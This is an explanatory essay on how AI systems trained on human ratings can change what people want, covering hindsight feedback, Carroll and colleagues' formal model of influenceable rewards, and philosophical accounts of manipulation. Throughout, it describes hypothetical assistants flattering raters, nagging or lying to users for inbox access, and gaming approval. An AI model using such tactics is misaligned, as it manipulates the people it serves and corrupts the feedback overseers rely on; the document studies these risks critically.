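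An AI mediator can also affect which way a group converges. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements intended to capture common ground between people who disagree. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it left groups less divided. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that in the same study, of 5,734 UK residents, support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. That would be a reason to keep individual ratings alongside the group's verdict in training data.

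Simulating deliberation seems much harder than simulating shopping outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used AI agents built from real survey records to re-create a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions later changed. Letting them debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each reason alone. A world model can use a record of whether a television has 8K resolution, but no record shows what a person would conclude after three days of argument.

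Giving raters more time also has mixed effects. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examined how people read pairs of answers before choosing one. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A slow rating may therefore come from careful checking or from indecision.

### Asking again after use

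The surest way to learn how someone judges an answer after using it is to ask them afterwards. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting two ratings of the same AI conversation, one immediately and one after a related event in the user's life. Its browser extension, BITE, prompts the user for a first rating when a conversation concerns a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. If the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows them the original exchange and prompts them to rate it again. It also requests permission to share their browsing history from between the two ratings, which may help explain any change.

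Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the pairs, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Ratings of relevance changed even more often, but in both directions. Of the five qualities tested, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, there is about a 23 percent chance of at least one such result even if nothing has changed. The study gives better evidence that people can give delayed ratings in daily life than it does that first ratings are usually too high.

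The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe that had seemed fine, but needed help from YouTube and ended up with less food than expected. The chatbot got a fact wrong in the first case, whereas the second involved both unclear instructions and a disappointed expectation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether revised ratings reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Answering repeated surveys can also change people, as it did one participant who became warier of chatbots' flattering feedback.

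### The later rater has changed too

Delayed ratings are most useful when an outcome comes soon and clearly contradicts what the user expected. Many outcomes do neither. Liang and colleagues proved that hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the period it covers gets longer. The part it misses can be as large as

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where N is the number of steps covered, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. Suppose the user with the job offer gives each month 99 percent of the weight of the previous month. Twelve months of hindsight could then miss up to 88 percent of the largest possible difference between moving and staying, and five years could still miss 54 percent. A developer who needs to train a model this year will have to use much shorter periods or simulate the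 rest.

Waiting also gives people time to get used to their choices. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Suppose the user is torn about the job and would rate advice to move or advice to stay 3 out of 5 today. After a year of following either one, they might rate it a 4. That rating would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that the advice was better than the alternative. A system trained on such ratings could earn high scores just by getting people to commit to something, as long as no obvious failure made them regret it.

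The system may also have changed the person directly. For example, a year of using the assistant may make someone care less about privacy. Training on the later rating would then reward the assistant for that change. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their utility formula that preferences stay fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a television purchase, but much less so for a year of using an assistant.

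Simulation lets a user read a realistic account of the coming year and judge it by their current values, before the assistant has had a year to influence them. But reading about longer hours is not the same as working them, and the user might reject a life that they would have come to value for good reasons. Waiting for the real outcome lets them learn from experience, but it also gives the assistant time to change what they want.

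## If the system changes what a person wants, which wants set the score?

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and tells it to refuse if she ever asks for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant can follow what Alice wanted originally or what she wants now, and neither choice is obviously wrong. The case is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. If its training rewarded her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be content with a result that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

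The example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which presents a formal model of such cases. It shows that every training method involves a choice, which people rarely discuss, about whose wants count towards the score and at what time.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning normally treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probabilities of where each action leads, and one reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a person whose wants can change.

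1. The world is in a state s and the person is in an evaluative state θ, which covers everything that affects how they judge the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
2. The system takes an action a.
3. The action can change the world, the person or both. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each new pair.
4. Every evaluative state has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so one and the same step can have several scores.

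For the assistant that seeks access to a user's inbox, s includes which messages it can open, and θ includes how much the user cares about privacy. If the assistant cheerfully reminds the user how many hours access would save, that might change θ but not s.

A person in one evaluative state can judge steps that happen while they are in another. For example, someone sober can have a firm view on whether friends should let them drive when drunk. The model therefore needs a separate reward function for each state θ, including those the person has left or may never enter.

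A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reachable evaluative state. An evaluative state is reachable if some policy could bring the person into it.

Measuring a system's influence on someone also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the evaluative states they pass through, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. The system doesn't have to aim at the change, so side effects count too.

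### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his old self. The original Bob scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. The converted Bob scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Each Bob also thinks the system should follow his wishes even when he has become the other Bob, so no policy is best for both and the case is normatively ambiguous.

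Suppose Bob starts with his original wants and the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step. Initial evaluation scores every step by those original wants. Real-time evaluation scores each step by the wants he has when that step begins, so the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Final evaluation scores every step, including the first, by the wants he ends up with.

| Steps | Doing nothing, by any of the rules | Influence, initial evaluation | Influence, real-time evaluation | Influence, final evaluation |
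|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under initial evaluation, influencing Bob never scores higher than doing nothing. Under real-time evaluation, H steps of influence score a total of 100(H − 2), while doing nothing scores 10H, so influence scores higher when H is at least 3. Under final evaluation, influence scores higher from the first step, because Bob approves of the conversion once he has been converted.

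Over ten steps, switching from inaction to influence raises the real-time total from 100 to 800 and lowers the initial total from 100 to −1,000. A system trained on real-time approval has hacked that approval if Bob's original wants are the true reward, but it has done its job well if the approval itself is the true reward.

Existing methods already come close to one rule or another. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to collect clicks is close to real-time evaluation, since each click reflects the user at that moment. RLHF is closer to final evaluation, because a rater judges an answer after reading it and being affected by it. Hindsight feedback after a real year with an assistant is final evaluation over a much longer period. Carroll and colleagues admit that these matches are loose. For example, RLHF looks more like a rule that ignores the future if a whole answer is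 treated as a single step. Real ratings also pool many people in many moods, so the reward model fits a mixture of their judgments that nobody chose.

### Can the scores be added up?

A defender of real-time evaluation could accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more from being a believer than he loses by becoming one. This assumes that the scores of the two Bobs are on a common scale, and another of the paper's examples shows why that assumption matters. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before they change, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. They prefer inaction both before and after the change. Over ten steps, inaction totals only 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last totals 185, because the changed person scores both options 20 points higher.

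If the marks measured happiness on a fixed scale, one could still argue that the change was worth making. Carroll and colleagues would instead respect the person's own verdict, which is the same in both states. Their position seems stronger for ratings, because a user who starts giving fives more freely is not necessarily better off.

Another reply is that the original Bob should have given conversion a lower score if it was so bad. To prevent it over ten steps, he would have to score the first act below −800, and over a hundred steps, below −8,900. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores to get his way, and the original Bob could lower his again, with no natural stopping point. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

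### The reluctant poet

Initial evaluation protects Bob. It is also appealing because a system would seem to have no reason to change a person's wants if later wants never enter the score.

Carroll and colleagues use a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this is wrong. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. Under initial evaluation, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, because his original wants set the score. Each step as a poet is worth −10 by his new wants, but the best policy would be the same if it were worth −10,000, because those later scores don't count.

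The policy keeps encouraging Derek after he has tried a life in the service of art and wants to stop. Some readers may think he is entitled to that life even if it makes him unhappy, since his original ambition did not depend on happiness. But the policy goes further than helping him try it.

Initial evaluation can also lock a person's wants in place. If Bob is already a believer when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he stops believing. A variant of a cooking video game shows the same effect. A player and a robot make soup together, and the player can carry onions to the pot or deliver plates. Doing either task makes the player enjoy it more. The player gives weight θ to onions and 1 − θ to plates. After the player carries an onion, θ becomes (1 + θ)/2, so someone with no interest in onions goes from 0 to 0.5. A robot that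 serves the player's original taste for plates gains by blocking the way to the onions, even when carrying one would help the team's score. Under real-time evaluation, the robot may block the plates instead, because each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves onions enjoys making it more.

Retraining on fresh preferences is a natural remedy, but it doesn't undo a lock-in. When developers ask the converted Bob what he wants now, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) does give a further reason to retrain, since a system tied to a user's past preferences becomes steadily more out of date as the user and society change.

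### Eight candidate rules

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Their failures mostly follow from the cases of Bob and Derek.

| Objective | Rule | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the person's wants at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if there are three or more steps |
| Final reward | Score every step by the wants at the end | Judgment improves with hindsight | Converts Bob even in one step |
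| Initial reward | Score every step by the wants at the start | Later wants can't affect the score | Locks in early wants, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the wants the person would probably have had without the system | People can change, but at their own pace | Makes Derek a poet, and gives no credit for growth the system helps with |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but allow only policies that leave the natural course of wants unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | Often allows little except inaction |
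| Myopic reward | Score only the next step, by current wants | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Still serves clickbait, and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | Score every step by one chosen evaluative state | If some wants are the right ones, use those | Someone has to choose, and Derek may still become a poet |
| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that every reachable evaluative state finds at least as good as inaction | No version of the person loses out | Often allows only inaction |

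Considered judgment is a form of privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in this category. Nobody ever reaches the state it privileges, so developers cannot collect ratings from anyone in it. Even choosing the right wants to privilege would not solve Derek's problem, because acting on a person's best wants can move the person away from them.

The natural shifts rule fails for Derek because he would have gone on dreaming of poetry if left alone. Judged by those wants, the policy that changes them scores higher. Preventing this requires an explicit ban on influence, as in the constrained rule, but that ban also rules out a tutor who gets a pupil interested in chemistry.

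### Why changing the horizon doesn't help

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Under real-time evaluation, converting Bob was worthwhile only if the horizon was at least three steps, so a horizon of two would have protected him. Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are generally safer.

Long horizons give influence time to pay for itself. Carroll and colleagues proved this for cases with two evaluative states, no chance events and a change that cannot be undone. Let r_after be the average real-time reward per step that some policy can achieve in the long run once the person has changed, and r_before the best long-run average without the change. If

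r_after − r_before > ε

for some positive ε, then with a long enough horizon every best policy under real-time evaluation changes the person. Getting the person to change takes a limited number of steps and so has a limited cost. The gain keeps growing with each further step, and eventually exceeds any fixed cost.

A system can raise its total score by changing what a person wants, even if the weekly gain is tiny, provided the gain lasts long enough. Suppose a user values privacy and rates each week with an assistant at 6. If the assistant nags for access, the user rates the next ten weeks at 2, then stops caring about privacy and rates every later week at 7. The nagging lowers the total by 40 points over those ten weeks and then adds 1 point a week, so it produces a higher total once the horizon is longer than 50 weeks. The theorem applies equally to a music teacher whose pupil puts up with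 ten dull weeks of scales and then enjoys playing for life.

Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is much the same.

Short horizons prevent some influence, because a system can't learn a twenty-step strategy if training covers only ten steps. But they also hide later harms. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less later, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also allow a system to learn strategies that build a habit over weeks. Influence doesn't always require planning ahead, since a chatbot can flatter a rater in a single reply.

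It can even be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system chooses one video at a time, but each prediction also covers how the user will respond to later recommendations. If developers keep retraining the system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that maximizes viewing time over the whole session. This reasoning depends on cleaner data than real systems have, so nobody knows how close actual recommenders come to that policy.

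No intermediate horizon is safe either. In one constructed case, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another case, it is best exactly when the horizon is odd. These cases are artificial, but a real system has many possible kinds of influence, each with its own range, and a horizon that rules out one may favour another.

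### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

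Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her in the same pattern. Yet many people who would side with the original Bob would side with the energized Diana, though others would find the nudges paternalistic. A rule that depends only on the scores and the transitions must recommend the same thing in both cases. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, every such rule gets one of them wrong. Education and indoctrination can also have the same scores and transitions, as when a teacher gives a bored pupil a love of poetry or a recruiter gives a lonely student a love of a cult.

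An obvious objection is that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, and that a fuller description would include it. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant, least of all as rewards. The objection is logically right, but the fuller description would need facts about how the change came about and whether it was good, and more scores from Bob would not supply those. If developers asked him whether his conversion was legitimate, the original Bob would say no and the converted Bob might well say yes.

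Giving a system one fixed reward function does not by itself avoid the choice between a person's earlier and later selves. A programmer can count the person's wants as part of the state of the world and use one reward function for everything, but that function still has to turn a step and a set of wants into a number. If it uses the wants of the moment, it is the same as real-time evaluation. Carroll and colleagues proved that whichever rule a developer picks, an ordinary MDP with a single reward function can express it, provided its states record the whole history.

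### Changes that every self accepts

One compromise is to give each self a weight, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed for people making decisions that will change them. In Bob's case, this favours conversion unless the original Bob gets more than about 65 percent of the weight. With equal weights, constant influence averages 0 per step and inaction averages −45, because the converted Bob has stronger feelings. Stronger feelings seem a poor reason to convert anyone, and the compromise again requires both Bobs to use the same scale.

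Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids weights. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total as scored by the evaluative state θ. ParetoUD then discards any such policy if another one is at least as good for every self and better for one of them. Each self only compares policies by its own scores, so nobody has to decide whether one Bob's 100 is worth the other's.

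The criterion does permit some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk them into either. The Taylor who is stuck, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore recommends persuading Taylor, though it leaves open which career to choose. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the criterion would be close to trivial because inaction always passes it. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but ParetoUD rejects it in Taylor's case because all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck.

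The objection is fairer as a prediction about practice. ParetoUD leaves Bob, Derek and Diana alone. It would let an assistant open a user's airline confirmations if the user would welcome that whether or not they cared much about privacy. But it would rule out full access to the inbox if any version of the user they could become would mind.

Another problem is that "reachable" covers every state that some policy could produce, including states that only brainwashing would produce. If a tutor could turn a pupil into someone who despises learning, that possible pupil has a veto over ordinary lessons, even though no sensible tutor would make that change. A more persuasive system could create more such selves, so the criterion allows it to do less. This caution may be welcome, but it depends on vetoes from possible selves whose judgment few people would trust.

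Comparing a system's actions with inaction creates a bias towards doing nothing. If a person's wants are the product of addiction, leaving them unchanged counts as the safe default, and the addicted self can block any treatment it dislikes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build it at all.

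### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good, and so proposes to limit its amount. Besides the test of reflective endorsement, it includes a rule called bounded influence. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

the distance d between the person's expected preferences under the two policies. A policy is admissible only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B and no single gap is larger than a cap δ.

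A user's concern for privacy might stay at 70 out of 100 under the baseline but fall by 2 points a week with the assistant. The weekly gaps are then 2, 4, 6 and so on, which add up to 90 after nine weeks and 110 after ten, so a budget of 100 runs out in the tenth week. Unlike ParetoUD, the rule allows moderate changes even if one of the user's conceivable selves would dislike them.

Because the formula adds up gaps over time, a lasting change keeps using up the budget. A shift of 5 points that never grows exceeds a budget of 100 in its twenty-first week, so the assistant would eventually be in breach if a reader permanently acquired a mild taste for poetry. The cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a cap of 10 allows an overnight jump of 9 points but not a slow drift to 11 over a year. And because the formula compares averages, a policy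 that is equally likely to raise or lower someone's concern by 30 points counts as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, since it compares the full range of outcomes. These faults look repairable, for example by budgeting the change from week to week or comparing whole distributions.

Choosing the baseline is harder. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. Suppose a pupil's interest in poetry would rise by 30 points with an AI tutor, by 28 with a human tutor and not at all without a tutor. The AI tutor's effect is then 2 points measured against the human tutor but 30 measured against no tutor, so the same lessons could be well within the budget or far beyond it. The paper also accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve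 addiction, discrimination or violence. It leaves open the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget, as choices that partly depend on values.

Whatever the baseline, someone has to estimate what the person would have wanted under it, and usage records are a poor guide. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that when people repeatedly choose the same kind of content, the cause may be what they liked before, what they have already seen, or both. A user's next request to an assistant may also be partly shaped by its previous replies. Developers could measure the average effect by randomly giving some users the assistant and others the baseline, but they still wouldn't know how much any particular user's wants had changed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant.

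A budget also measures only how far people's wants move. An assistant might lower a user's concern for privacy by 5 points either by truthfully explaining how the company protects the messages or by falsely claiming that nobody can read them. *Constructive Alignment* has a separate rule against making people's factual errors worse, which would exclude the lie. But that rule would not apply if the assistant got the same 5-point drop by wearing the user down with true but endless reminders, and these would use up as much of the budget as the honest explanation.

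## What separates persuading a rater from manipulating one?

People object to how lies and nagging change a person, which a limit on the size of the change does not address. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a way of influencing someone illegitimate. Whether illegitimate influence on a rater also counts as reward hacking is a separate question.

Five cases help to test the accounts:

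- A teacher spends a term guiding a student through atonal music, which has no home key. The student found it ugly at first and ends up loving it.
- A music app keeps slipping the same song between a listener's favourites. After thirty plays the listener likes it, an example of what psychologists call the mere exposure effect.
- A chatbot compliments a reader on their excellent taste in poetry just before asking them to rate the goldfish poem.
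- An assistant asks for access to a user's inbox. It truthfully describes the hours this would save and leaves out that the company's staff can read the messages.
- The assistant tells the user that nobody at the company can read the messages, which is false.

Hardly anyone would object to the lessons or defend the lie, so getting either case wrong counts heavily against an account. The other three cases are more open to dispute.

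### Damage to a person's reasoning

Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning. The lie about the inbox does, since the user has to conclude from it that access is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason excludes most everyday manipulation. Subliminal advertising would fit that idea if it worked as well as people imagine, because viewers would act on a message they never had a chance to consider.

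A definition that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. It would include graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new. It would also include dressing up for a job interview, where the candidate hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify. Even a music teacher's obvious delight in a piece would count, since it may do more to win the student over than any explanation.

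Several philosophers hold instead that manipulation makes a person's thinking worse. In 1996 Robert Noggle argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most to the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The lie is meant to create a false belief. The one-sided pitch keeps attention away from the staff's access, and the compliment creates a warm feeling that has nothing to do with the poem. The teacher does the reverse by helping the student notice more of what is in the music.

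The repeated song is harder to judge because it is unclear what ideal someone could fall short of by liking a song. If it is a mistake to like a song because it is familiar, people make that mistake with many of the songs they grew up with.

Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whose ideals count. Some say influence is manipulative only if the influencer regards the belief or feeling they encourage as faulty, so a sincere recruiter for a cult manipulates nobody. Others say the belief or feeling must actually be faulty, so someone must decide whether a love of atonal music is a fault before concluding that the teacher didn't manipulate anyone. In matters of taste, that decision may have no basis except people's approval, which the teacher has changed.

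Many of these definitions also require an intention, which a trained system may not have. Michael Klenk's 2022 account requires less, defining manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals any reason to do, think or feel as the influencer wishes. Training on approval fits this description well because it rewards compliments that raise ratings, whether or not they tell the reader anything about the poem.

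### Hidden influence and open pressure

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and colleagues see manipulation as a threat to autonomy because people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't know about.

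By this definition, the repeated song is a good candidate for manipulation, at least if the listener hasn't noticed the pattern and the app has learned when repetition works best. The teacher's methods are mostly in plain view. The user can see every sentence of the one-sided pitch, but not what it leaves out. The reader can see the compliment, but may not realize that it raises ratings. Some philosophers therefore say that the influencer's intention is what's hidden, which again raises the problem of systems that may have no intentions.

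Nagging is a counterexample to both versions. A parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone knows what is going on and what the teenager wants, and may give in anyway. Other philosophers therefore treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from medical ethics, a patient who has no false beliefs and has missed nothing agrees to take a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusal would be upsetting.

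Trickery and pressure seem to have little in common, but Noggle (2025) argues that both manipulate people by producing mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging makes a mistake of will rather than belief, because they act against their own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure always works this way. The patient, for instance, might sensibly decide that taking a pill is worth it to keep a good relationship with the doctor. Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that any definition will work, and describes manipulation as a matter of degree with several typical features, such as exploiting a person's weaknesses and being hard to see through.

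The order of arguments can also influence users without their noticing. An assistant has to mention either privacy or convenience first, and that choice may determine the user's settled view. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards better decisions) have argued that deliberate framing can't be manipulative when some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. Passengers inevitably bump into one another, but that does not excuse Jones for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Similarly, an assistant that puts the most relevant fact first differs from one whose training favored whichever order got users to grant access, even if both produce the same words.

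### Asking the person, before and after

Another approach is to let the person decide beforehand what influence is acceptable. The music student would agree to the lessons, perhaps because they suspect the music contains something they can't yet hear. The reader is unlikely to agree to compliments meant to raise a score. Few users would agree to hear only one side of a question about their inbox, let alone a lie. Listeners might disagree about whether the repeated song is acceptable.

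It matters whether the earlier self is judging the method or the result. People often reject results they would later be glad of, as Diana rejects her trainer's nudges when she is tired. They can still agree to a method, such as a course of lessons, without knowing how it will change them. But a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose a user's concern for privacy is 70 out of 100, and at each point they would accept any experience that lowers it by no more than 5. Fourteen experiences that each lower it by 5 would bring it to 0, a change the user might have refused at the start.

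The later self has the advantage of knowing what the change is like. The student can now hear how a piece holds together, which the earlier self could not. But the change may also have produced the approval. A cult that reveres jazz might use psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. A member who had no interest in jazz before joining may now be deeply grateful for the change.

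Some invented numbers show how much the gratitude is worth as evidence. Suppose half of all changes in people's tastes come about fairly and half through manipulation, and that 90 percent of the people whose tastes changed fairly are glad of it. If only 30 percent of manipulated people are glad, a glad person has a 75 percent chance of having changed fairly, up from 50 percent. If 90 percent of manipulated people are glad, the chance stays at 50 percent and approval is no evidence either way. If 99 percent are glad, approval is slight evidence of manipulation. Training a system to satisfy users would raise the share of manipulated people who are glad, so approval would become weaker evidence of fair change as the system got better at satisfying them.

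### What full disclosure adds

A stricter test is to tell the later self how the change came about before asking whether they are glad of it. This works well on influence that depends on ignorance, because disclosure removes the ignorance. The philosopher Alan Strudler described a kind of manipulation that succeeds "only because the person is unaware" of the chain of events behind it. The user who learns that staff can read the messages may well withdraw permission, and the reader who learns that the chatbot compliments everyone may revise their rating. Suppose that, after disclosure, 85 percent of the people who changed fairly are still glad but only 10 percent of those who were manipulated are. In the example above, a person who is still glad would then have an 89 percent chance of having changed fairly.

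Disclosure helps much less when the influence has changed the standards by which the person judges it. The cult member may know every detail of the methods and still think that a love of jazz justified them. Telling the listener about the thirty plays probably won't make the song unpleasant again, though they might resent the app. A person can be glad to have quit smoking and furious at the doctor who lied about a scan to make them do it. A useful test would therefore ask separately about the result and the method.

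The timing of disclosure also matters. Telling people about a method beforehand lets them refuse it, but can spoil harmless methods. The teacher might play a piece without naming the composer so that the student listens without prejudice, and announcing this trick would defeat it. Disclosing afterwards allows the trick, but it also allows anything else the person can be persuaded to forgive. One compromise is to describe the methods in general terms at the start, so that the student knows the teacher will sometimes withhold a name.

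Disclosure is also more trustworthy when it comes from a log or from someone with no stake in the user's answer, because training may reward an assistant for describing its own influence flatteringly.

### Who controls the change

Some work on AI treats these questions as part of a "value change problem", which is how to build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. One account developed for this problem bases legitimacy on self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

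Suppose a man finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and could give up at any time. He and the cult member both end up loving jazz, so the difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Someone whose video feed gradually fills with jazz falls in between. They can close the app, but they never set out to learn about jazz, and the feed serves the company's revenue and may encourage compulsive watching. The repeated song seems to be a similar mixture.

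The one-sided pitch shows a gap in the account based on self-determination. The user can end the conversation or look up the company's policy at any time, but has no reason to, because they don't know anything is missing. That freedom is of little use without the facts that would lead someone to change course, so the account also needs a rule about information, much like the one against hidden influence.

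Self-determination doesn't always require the ability to stop, either. Having a child will probably change what parents care about, and they can't reverse the decision halfway through. People also absorb many of their values from friends without deciding to. Self-determination is therefore better understood as a matter of degree.

A good result doesn't show that someone was persuaded rather than manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away supports her own decision and may be right to do it, but an honest way would have been better, if there was one.

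An assistant can also prevent legitimate change without tricking or pressuring anyone, for instance by locking in a reader's early taste for rhymed couplets.

*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes that when a person and an AI system discuss values, each should be about equally likely to change the other's mind. A good teacher would fail this test, since lessons usually change the student much more than the teacher, and two people who lied to each other with equal success would pass it. Still, the test catches an imbalance of persuasive power that the other criteria can miss. A system that won nearly every argument about values would be a concern even if it never lied.

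However, equality would be easy to fake. A chatbot can concede a point without lastingly changing its behavior, and if users enjoy winning arguments, training on their ratings will encourage concessions. There is also a tension in the proposal. When a reader compared it to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the author replied that the AI would never drive changes in people's values, which seems to rule out discussions in which either side might persuade the other.

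### Rules, a benchmark and a survey

Developers have had to write rules while philosophers still disagree. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, calls for helpfulness without actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". The lie about the inbox is plainly deceptive. The true but one-sided pitch is deceptive only if leaving something out can deceive, and the compliment and the repeated song need not involve deception.

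OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. A separate honesty rule treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. The one-sided pitch would therefore normally break the rules. The document allows most persuasion that users request, so if someone says that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind, the assistant should try. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list the rule about agendas among the main changes in an August 2026 update.

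The word "agenda" raises the same problem as definitions that require intention, because a chatbot can learn to flatter readers without having a goal of its own. OpenAI's rules also let a company that builds on the model set its point of view. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI forbids the model to pursue goals covertly without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", which can be the developer's. The person being influenced may not have consented, although OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit some intentional deception.

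In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure value manipulation and five other behaviours that affect people's control over their lives. They used a language model to write 500 test messages for each behaviour. In the value manipulation tests, a simulated user has an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between acting on it and keeping a conventional benefit, such as money. An assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. A second language model grades the answers.

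The 25 models averaged 42.1 percent, the highest average for any of the six behaviours. Meta's models scored 56.2 percent and xAI's 52.0 percent. Anthropic's scored lowest, at 25.1 percent, although they did best across all six behaviours together. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

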